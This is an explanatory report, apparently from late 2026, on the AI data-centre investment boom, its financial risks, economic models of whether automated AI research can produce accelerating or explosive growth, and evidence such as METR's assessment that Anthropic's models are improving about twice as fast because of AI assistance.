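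Between May 2024 and March 2025, local opponents blocked $18 billion of data centre projects and delayed another $46 billion, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks their campaigns. These sums are small beside the companies' plans, and a developer that loses one site can often try another town. Opposition grew sharply during 2026. In November's midterm elections, voters favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a note by the broker JM Financial, summarised by NDTV Profit. AI shares then fell, and the S&P 500 dropped by 4.4%, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). A vote is a deliberate brake on the loop, but rising power bills can provoke it, so the loop itself causes some of the opposition.

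Borrowing has become more expensive. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was about 5.08% on 4 December, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Midday, Dec. 4* (2026), compared with about 4.3% in the Citrini memo's account of late 2026. Inflation, which The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) puts at 3.8%, explains part of this, and AI borrowing may too.

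Higher interest rates do little to slow spending on chips, because chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. If a company repays a loan in equal yearly instalments, a rise in the interest rate from 6% to 7% adds just under 3% to each payment on a five-year loan for chips, but almost 10% on a 25-year loan for a building. About 75% of Microsoft's capital spending now goes to short-lived equipment such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier. House builders would therefore cut back well before Microsoft did, which could even free up workers and materials for data centres. Young companies that rent out chips and rely on borrowed money are more vulnerable, because lenders may refuse to lend to them at any interest rate.

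Investors have become much more doubtful about the boom. By late November, South Korea's main share index was 48.5% below its 2026 peak and an index of US chip makers was 40.1% below, although the S&P 500 had lost only 8.1%. Alphabet's shares fell 12.3% in one day after it reported that cloud revenue had doubled. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, cited by PYMNTS Intelligence, 52% expected at least one big cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending.

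So far this doubt has affected share prices more than construction. The four largest spenders kept their plans for 2026 almost unchanged. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior executives at large US companies in the summer, and none planned to cut their AI budgets. Contracts would also delay any cuts. Alphabet has committed to more than $1 trillion in future purchases, leases and other obligations, so much of its spending would continue for a while even if its managers lost faith in AI.

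### Has demand made automation more expensive?

In February, Flight argued that demand for compute would raise its price until people were cheaper than AI for many tasks. His two later notes help test this argument, although his employer, Citadel Securities, trades in the markets he writes about.

*The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, April 2026) argues that compute use grows with the square of a task's complexity. An AI agent rereads its earlier work at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process), the agent must read 55,000 tokens for a 10-step job and about 5 million for a 100-step job, or 92 times as many. AI companies store and reuse earlier calculations, so the cost grows more slowly than the amount of reading.

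Flight's example is Uber, whose technology chief said in April that he had already used up his AI budget. If the budget was for the whole calendar year, Uber was spending about 3.5 times as fast as planned. That shows how badly a company can underestimate its AI use, but it doesn't show that AI prices were rising.

By August, the average price of a token, weighted by use, had fallen 40% since the end of June, according to Flight. AI spending per employee still rose in July, by 9% at the median firm in Ramp's data and by 49% in the top 1%. If the whole price drop came in July, the median firm must have used about 80% more tokens per employee that month. Flight concludes that demand is elastic, meaning that firms spend more on AI in total when it gets cheaper.

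The dates don't match exactly, since the 40% price drop runs into August, and AI spending was already growing before prices fell. The average price also drops when customers switch to weaker models, even if no model gets cheaper. These problems make the elasticity uncertain, but there is little evidence here that scarcity was making automation more expensive.

Chip rents moved differently from token prices. Flight reports that the rent for an H100, an older Nvidia chip, fell 41% from its May peak to its June low, then rose 20%, leaving it about 29% below the peak. The newer B200 cost about $6.17 an hour in August, slightly more than at its May peak. Software improvements and competition between AI companies seem to have lowered token prices even if compute stayed scarce.

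Evidence from outside Citadel mostly supports the same conclusion. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark typically fell about 50-fold a year, though the rate varied enormously between tests. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter after aggressive price cuts, which is consistent with elastic demand. But its new models could also explain the increase, and its revenue run rate then stayed flat for two months.

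The natural brake that Flight described in February has therefore not worked so far, and his own August data are some of the best evidence against it. Cheap tokens help firms automate, but AI companies still have to pay for the chips. The analyst Benedict Evans, cited by NPR, warns that competition between similar models could leave these companies little profit. If so, investors would bear most of the cost of scarce compute, and this would slow the investment loop without protecting workers.

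### How the loop could reverse

*Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), by the economist Charles Kindleberger, draws on the work of Hyman Minsky to describe how such booms end. A real change, such as a new technology, creates profitable opportunities. Investors expect the gains to continue and borrow to make larger bets, which drives up the prices of the assets they buy. When the gains disappoint, prices fall but the debts remain. Borrowers sell assets to repay them, prices fall further, and lenders become reluctant to lend to anyone. The railway bubble ended in the Panic of 1873, even though railways transformed transport.

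Minsky sorted borrowers into three groups by how much of their debt payments their income could cover. Hedge borrowers, the safest, can pay both interest and principal from their income. Speculative borrowers can pay the interest but have to borrow again when the loan falls due. Ponzi borrowers, who aren't necessarily committing fraud, can't pay even the interest and need new money or rising asset prices to survive. During a long boom, lenders become less cautious and more borrowers end up in the riskier groups.

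Microsoft is clearly a hedge borrower. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta can easily afford their existing debts, but they now need reserves or outside money to keep expanding at their current pace. OpenAI resembles a Ponzi borrower because it needs new money to pay its ordinary bills, but it never has to repay the money it raises by selling shares.

A reversal would spread through the same links as the boom. On 4 December, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was falling short of its revenue targets, Oracle's shares fell by almost 10% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out chips, by nearly 13%, according to *Nvidia Aktie stürzt über 8 Prozent ab* (2026). Nvidia's troubles with its financial reporting also weighed on shares that day. Oracle is building data centres for OpenAI under a contract worth about $300 billion, and if OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe the money it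 had borrowed for the data centres. Nvidia would have to honour its guarantees and would sell fewer chips. Lenders would then charge other data-centre builders more, and AI companies would have less compute for new models.

Chip makers would suffer first, because their sales depend on how fast the stock of chips grows. Suppose a cloud company owns 100 chips, replaces 20 of them a year and adds 30 more, so it buys 50. If it adds only 10, it buys 30. Its compute is still growing, but the chip maker's sales have fallen by 40%.

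A cut in this spending might have a modest direct effect on the United States. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is a little over 2% of GDP. If they halved it, and 60% of what they buy is imported, as in the invented data centre, American GDP would fall by less than half a per cent before any further effects. Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the rest.

Falling share prices could do more damage. Analysts at J.P. Morgan, cited by NPR, found that 42 AI-related companies accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in the S&P 500's price since early 2024. The economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated that Americans cut their annual spending by about three cents for each dollar of stock-market wealth they lose. On that estimate, a $10 trillion loss would reduce consumer spending by about $300 billion a year, or almost 1% of GDP.

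Whether a slump became a financial crisis would depend largely on debt. NPR notes that the dot-com crash of 2000 led to a fairly mild recession, partly because borrowing had played a smaller role in that boom. When a company raises money by selling shares, as Anthropic has done, investors can lose that money without anyone defaulting. The growing volume of bonds, leases, and guarantees like Nvidia's makes the AI boom more dangerous than share prices alone suggest.

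A bust would also leave a lot of chips behind. After the telecom crash, unused fibre-optic cables made internet connections cheap for years. Chips age much faster than cables, so compute would stay cheap for less time, but it would be cheap just as struggling firms were looking for savings. The bust could therefore strengthen the displacement loop for a few years, although it would also slow the development of better models.

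Share prices had fallen by early December 2026, but construction had not yet fallen. JM Financial attributes the sell-off to the cost of money, political resistance to data centres and the quality of the financing, rather than to company earnings, which were still strong. It regards OpenAI's smaller and cheaper funding round as the first sign that outside investors might stop supporting weaker customers. The next evidence should come in late January, when the large cloud companies are due to publish detailed spending plans for 2027.

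## When automated research makes growth accelerate

If investment in data centres falls, AI can still improve as long as researchers find better ways to use the chips that companies already own. In the research loop, AI systems do part of that work. The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for such a loop in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

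Good's argument shows that a loop exists, but not that it speeds up. A machine might take 12 months to design its successor, with each new machine working twice as fast as the last. If every design needs the same amount of work, the next two take six months and then three. If each design instead needs three times as much work as the last, they take 18 months and then 27. Machines still build better machines, but progress slows down. For progress to speed up, research ability has to grow faster than the difficulty of the research, a condition Good left out.

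Cunningham and colleagues distinguish full automation of research from self-sustaining acceleration. Under full automation, AI can do the work as well as people at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. An AI company's progress could still be slowing after it had fully automated its research.

### The growth threshold

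Economists usually describe the race between ability and difficulty with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

New technology per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most one and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the amount of new technology they produce each year by only 41%. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones.

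When technology improves by 1%, the amount of new technology produced each year changes by r per cent. The number r, called the total elasticity, counts every route by which existing technology affects new technology. The growth rate is new technology per year divided by existing technology, so the improvement changes the numerator by r per cent and raises the denominator by 1%. Growth therefore accelerates if r is above one, stays constant if r equals one, and slows if r is below one.

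With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below one whenever ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Bloom and others that found values well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Those industries kept progress steady only by employing more and more researchers.

AI changes the calculation because better technology can supply researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out the simplest case, in which AI does all the research and A measures how efficiently it uses compute. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. L then rises in step with A, and r becomes 1 − β + λ. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, which is Good's missing condition. Duplication matters because a million copies of an AI may all try the same idea. Limits on how much research can run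 in parallel could delay an explosion, according to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

The table follows a technology that starts at a level of 1 and grows by 5% a year at first.

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 39 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
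| 40 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

After ten years, the highest level of technology is only 14% above the lowest, so the three cases would be hard to tell apart with a rough measure. After 20 years, annual growth has fallen to 3.3% in the first case and risen to 10% in the last. Progress continues even when r is below one. In the spending examples, a loop weaker than one levelled off, but here the loop affects the speed of progress, so technology quadruples in 40 years even in the slowest case.

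The value of r depends partly on how progress is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly constant rate on the usual rating scale, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both measures describe the same games, so anyone claiming that AI progress is accelerating needs a reason to prefer one of them.

### Why technology doesn't become infinite

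No real technology would reach infinity in year 40, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to. Researchers use such equations to describe part of a process, much as biologists use exponential growth to describe bacteria before they run out of food.

Several limits could stop AI from improving. Silicon chips have a best possible design, and so do neural networks, the type of program behind current AI. Training data may lack some kinds of knowledge. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. As AI approached a limit, each improvement would be smaller than the last until progress leveled off.

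A higher ceiling lets an explosion go further but makes little difference to its timing or the growth leading up to it. With r at 1.5, technology in the table would reach 100 times its starting level in year 36 and 10,000 times by the middle of year 39.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that an AI completes with 50% success, based on how long they take skilled humans. Ord points out that an AI that never failed at the kinds of task in the test would have an infinite score, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

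### Weak links in research

AI is more likely to take over research one task at a time than all at once. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied this case in 2017. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes their simplest version as having one parameter that plays the role of r. Aghion, Jones and Jones also applied the task model to research, with AI taking over some tasks while people keep the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, the tasks left to people hold back everything else. Very fast progress on the automated tasks then can't sustain faster growth, which is why the three economists stressed full automation.

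Economists call such tasks weak links. Charles Jones has illustrated the effect with software. In an economy where software accounts for 2% of output and the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is 0.5, making software x times as productive makes total output 1 ÷ (0.98 + 0.02/x) times as large. Doubling software productivity adds 1% to output, a tenfold rise adds 1.8%, and infinitely productive software adds about 2%. If the people who used to write software also moved to other work, that last gain would be about 4%.

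The same arithmetic allows much larger gains when AI can do most of the work. Suppose AI does a share of research tasks at no cost and in any quantity, while a fixed number of people concentrate on the rest. At an elasticity of 0.5, research output is then at most 1 ÷ (human share of tasks)² times what those people could produce alone. If AI does 2% of tasks, the maximum gain is again about 4%. If it does half, output can at most quadruple. The limit is 100 times at 90% and 10,000 times at 99%.

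These limits are all finite, so a research loop with a fixed share of human tasks eventually slows down. But the limit rises steeply as the human share shrinks. Weak links therefore slow the loop strongly if automation stalls partway, but much less if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks.

### Efficiency and capability

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) works out how fast AI would have to take over those tasks. He objects that Jones's equation adds up all research effort, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

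His own model has two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research each unit of compute does on those tasks, and it rises when AI does them better or with less compute. The table applies his formula to an invented laboratory with 1,000 human researchers, a fixed stock of chips and an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI's work, in human researchers | Total research, in human researchers |
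|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 900,000 | 92,000 |
| 99% | 900,000 | 841,000 |

An AI that learns more tasks without becoming more efficient does not increase research here, because it spreads the same computing power over more kinds of work. Making it 100 times as efficient without teaching it new tasks raises research only about ninefold, since people still have to do a tenth of the tasks. Both improvements together raise research 84-fold.

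Tadepalli concludes that self-sustaining acceleration requires both efficiency and automation to improve fast enough, and that the slower one sets the pace. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both efficiency and the limit that human tasks impose. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the second requires cutting the human share of tasks by over 29% per doubling. If tasks could not replace each other at all, the share would have to fall by more than half.

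Tadepalli's estimates suggest efficiency is closer to its threshold, so efficient automated researchers may be harder to obtain than versatile ones. But his model leaves out the compute labs use for experiments, so a lab could meet both his conditions and still be short of chips. The model also assumes AI never takes over the last human tasks, so it cannot describe what happens after full automation.

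### Several technologies that improve each other

AI could improve chips as well as software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops would sustain acceleration on its own. Its subjective estimates are about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are probably also the slowest. Ord notes that designing a better training method takes months, whereas designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

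Loops that are too weak alone can accelerate together. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive the condition for a whole network of technologies. In an invented example with two of them, a 1% improvement in software or chips has these effects on the flow of new ideas:

| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
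| New software ideas | +0.6% | +0.4% |
| New chip ideas | +0.9% | +0.6% |

A 1% improvement in software or chips raises new ideas in the same technology by only 0.6% (an elasticity of 0.6), so either technology's growth would fade on its own. But if software improves by 2% and chips by 3%, new software ideas rise by 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.4%, and new chip ideas by 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.6%. Each increase is 1.2 times that technology's own improvement, so both technologies grow faster than before.

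In general, growth accelerates if there is some mix of improvements to which every technology responds more than proportionally. In symbols, the table is a matrix M, whose entry in row i and column j is the elasticity of new ideas in technology i with respect to the level of technology j. For the mix v = (2, 3), Mv = 1.2v, so 1.2 is an eigenvalue of M. The largest eigenvalue, written ρ(M), measures the combined strength of all the loops, and the condition for acceleration is ρ(M) > 1. With a single technology, M contains only r, and the condition becomes r > 1.

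Acceleration in this example requires both cross-links. If better chips did nothing for software research, the strength would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, however much software helped chip designers. When neither technology can accelerate alone, the product of the two cross-links has to exceed the product of the amounts by which each technology's own feedback falls short of one. Here the cross-links multiply to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the shortfalls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the condition is met.

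Under this condition, Davidson and colleagues calculate that growth would become explosive if AI did 13% of tasks in every part of the economy, and that the long-run growth rate would double at 8%. Chip research has faced weaker diminishing returns than most fields, so automating a task there does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production. In one simulation, automating all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years.

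These results assume an elasticity of substitution of one, which rules out bottlenecks. Under that assumption, a million times as many AI workers on 13% of a sector's tasks would make its output about six times as large, whereas at an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number could raise it by only about a third. The 13% figure is therefore best read as a lower bound on the automation required. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important, but argue that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. One of the four authors, Anton Korinek, now works at an institute run by Anthropic, but he did this research before joining.

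Crossing the threshold also doesn't mean an explosion is near. In the single-technology model, technology becomes infinite after 1 ÷ ((r − 1) × g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. At 5% initial growth, that is 40 years if r is 1.5 and 400 years if r is 1.05, and something else would probably change long before then.

### Adding the investment loop

Revenue can strengthen the research loop by paying for compute. Cunningham and colleagues apply the network condition to this case and find three ways better AI leads to still better AI. It can improve the algorithms directly, bring in revenue that buys more data and training compute, and bring in revenue that buys compute for experiments and automated researchers, which improve the algorithms.

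An invented AI company shows how the routes add up. Making its algorithms 1% more efficient makes its AI 1% more capable. A 1% gain in capability raises the flow of new algorithmic ideas by 0.3% and revenue by 0.4%. Adding 1% to both training compute and data makes the AI 0.5% more capable, and adding 1% to all research compute yields 0.4% more new ideas. Existing ideas also help researchers find new ones, so 1% more existing ideas raises the flow of new ones by 0.5%. This doubles the strength of any route that passes through algorithms, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2.

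| Route | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI improves algorithms | 0.3 × 2 | 0.60 |
| Revenue buys training compute and data | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Revenue buys compute for research | 0.4 × 0.4 × 2 | 0.32 |
| Total | | 1.12 |

The company's research loop would fade if its compute stayed fixed, but revenue raises the total above one. Limits on data-centre construction would therefore slow research as well as investment. If a power shortage kept the company from adding compute, for example, the total would fall back to 0.6.

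The calculation assumes that compute and data grow in step with revenue. A company can raise its revenue partly by taking customers from rivals, so the loop may look stronger for one company than for the industry. The sum also shows only whether growth accelerates, not how soon. A new algorithm can spread within a company in weeks, but a data centre takes years to plan and build. The two loops together might therefore produce a slow acceleration over a decade, even if the research loop alone died out within months.

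### How long an acceleration lasts

The equations so far assume that every improvement feeds back immediately. But a laboratory has to test an idea and train a model before that model can contribute to the next idea. Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of the loop the generation time, and he shows that it largely determines whether growth can head towards infinity.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined that AI researchers might take over the work of doubling computer speeds. If the first doubling took two years, the researchers would then run twice as fast and finish the second in one year, the third in six months, and the fourth in three months. If this pattern continued, they would complete infinitely many doublings within four years.

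Building and testing a chip takes some time however fast the designers think. If each doubling of speed takes at least a month, the first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one takes a month. Growth then becomes exponential, so speed never becomes infinite, but it still reaches a million times its starting level in just over five years.

Ord proves that technology can become infinite in finite time only if the time between AI generations shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If each generation takes at least a month, a year contains at most 12 improvements, and their total is finite however large each one is. If generations did shorten fast enough, even the same small improvement each time would be enough. Ord considers it very unlikely that laboratories could cut the time for the whole research process to nearly zero. AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model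 in seconds, but those are a small part of what makes it a better researcher.

He therefore thinks a limited explosion in several phases is plausible. Technology would first grow at the pace of human researchers, then accelerate as AI shortens each cycle. Once the cycles cannot get any shorter, technology would grow at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off near some ceiling. The length of the acceleration depends on how much the cycles can shorten.

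This also makes an explosion hard to recognise while it is happening. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would clearly be an acceleration, but if that pattern continued, technology would still be finite at every date. An elasticity above one over a few years is evidence of an explosion, but Ord stresses that it can't confirm one, because the elasticity might change later. A measurement below one can't rule out an explosion either.

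A one-time speedup in research could be almost as disruptive as continued acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast and it then stayed at that speed, the world would see a decade of progress every year. Safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the usual time to respond to each advance.

### Why progress may come in spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of AI research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

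Training a model might involve two steps that each use 50 units of compute. If AI halves the compute needed for the second step in each round of research, the total falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, 56.25 and about 53. Efficiency improves by 33% in the first round, 20% in the second, 11% in the third and 6% in the fourth. AI keeps getting better at the second step, but the first step now uses nearly all the compute. Progress picks up again only if AI improves that step too.

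A spurt could easily look like the start of an explosion. At first, growth speeds up in both, and the strength of the feedback loop can exceed one. To tell them apart, researchers would have to know which parts of the work AI was improving and how much further those parts could improve.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where researchers can check results with little time and computing. An engineer can quickly measure whether new code runs a model faster. Judging a new model architecture takes much longer, because its advantages may show up only after an expensive training run. Spurts would therefore begin in the parts of AI research where results are easiest to measure.

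The research loop could also accelerate without greatly raising GDP or the number of jobs that AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic output. AI could become much better at optimising code and proving theorems, which are both easy to check, while improving slowly at jobs with little data to learn from or no clear way to grade the result. AI would then earn less revenue than expected from its technical progress, and so add less to the investment loop.

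## How strong the research loop is inside AI companies

A few private companies own most of the data needed to calculate how strong the research loop is. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues combined the public estimates and concluded that the loop was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. Two months later METR, whose staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Both findings can be right, because a loop whose strength is well below one can still double the speed of progress.

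### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues measure a model's capability by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Three numbers determine how much that one-point gain adds to the next model's score when researchers use the better model to build it.

The strength of the research loop depends on three quantities. The first is how much research effort rises when AI capability rises. Research effort combines the work of human researchers, the compute for their experiments and the compute that runs AI researchers. The second is the return to research, or how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort rises by 1%. If a new training method reaches the same score with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The third is how much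 the ECI rises when algorithms become more efficient.

When progress is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that efficiency had roughly tripled each year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies and the world's stock of AI chips have also each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1.

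For the third number, they assume that better algorithms help a model exactly as much as extra training compute does. Across the models in Epoch's data, 1% more training compute goes with an ECI score about 0.065 points higher, which makes the response 6.5. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would then add about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score.

Almost no data exist for the first number, so the paper calculates how large it would have to be to reach the threshold. With a return of 1 and a response of 6.5, a one-point gain in the ECI leads to another point if it raises research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

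The actual figure seems to be lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming agent Claude Code in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic engineers surveyed in 2026 said that Claude made them four times as productive (a fourfold "uplift"). Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56. To reach the threshold, the uplift over those 16 points would have to be almost twelvefold.

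### How easily the answer changes

Several of these inputs could be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to change the conclusion.

| Change to the calibration | Return to research | Extra effort per ECI point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| Uplift is twofold, not fourfold | 1 | 4.3% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold uplift, but human work is a third of research effort | 1 | 2.9% | 0.19 |
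| Algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year | 1.14 | 8.7% | 0.64 |
| Return to research is 1.8 | 1.8 | 8.7% | 1.0 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 2.1 | 8.7% | 1.2 |

Ho's 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Estimates for the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, and at tenfold the loop would already sustain itself. The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. If effort grew fivefold a year instead of threefold, the return would fall to about 0.7 and the loop strength to about 0.4.

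Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high. It also describes how much faster engineers do their own tasks, and they may still have to wait for experiments. In addition, the engineers were describing Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16-point lead used in the calibration is that of Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point is smaller.

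Companies' spending gives another estimate of the first number. Data from 2023 imply that a one-point gain in the ECI makes each unit of AI labour worth 15% to 30% more. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, one point raises its total research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. Even if the gain in value is 30%, AI labour would have to take more than half of the budget to reach the threshold, and at 15% the whole budget would not quite be enough. This method suggests that the survey answers are too optimistic, but the data are old and companies do not publish the spending shares.

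But the loop may be stronger now than the calibration implies, because the calibration averages over more than a year in which AI became much more useful to researchers. In a note for METR, their employer, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the companies report

Companies have published evidence that AI is doing more of their research, though nearly all of it is self-reported. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it counts code without accounting for its quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Anthropic test, which compared the choices that Claude and human researchers made at decision points in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview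 made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models.

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). In its own post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that the share was under 1% in February and that people still supervise this work. It also said that its models made the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges its own contribution would affect the result.

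Even if the 26% figure were accurate, it would not show how much faster research has become. If Claude did 26% of research tasks at no cost and gave no help with the rest, research would be at most about 1.8 times as fast, according to the weak-link formula from the previous section with an elasticity of 0.5. Claude's help with tasks that people lead would raise this figure, while the time spent supervising Claude would lower it.

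OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute that runs AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not publish the starting share, so the increase could have been from 0.05% to 5% or from 0.5% to 50%. According to Cunningham and colleagues, company tests of models' research skill give mixed results. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but rarely solved complex debugging problems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028.

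Staff surveys are the least reliable of these sources. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noted from its own research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold figure from Anthropic's engineers.

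### An outside look at Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR takes no payment for such work, but it did get free use of Anthropic's models. The assessment is not fully independent of the September calibration, because METR also helped fund that paper.

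METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI and found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. In NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR describes this as Anthropic making as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

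The estimate depends on the choice of models and methods. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR added models from other companies, it got 1.4 times. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

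METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to one such factor, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Researchers could have invented those models without much help from AI.

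Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this criticism but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

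Anthropic's published estimates have also changed. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic stated in the public version of a document that it had not reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company called it plausible that it had. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

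| Source | Anthropic's speed relative to its earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Public risk report, August | below 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, November | 1.9 |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's November figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased models, so the difference doesn't show the loop strengthening from one month to the next. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for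 dramatic acceleration.

### What a doubled pace says about the loop

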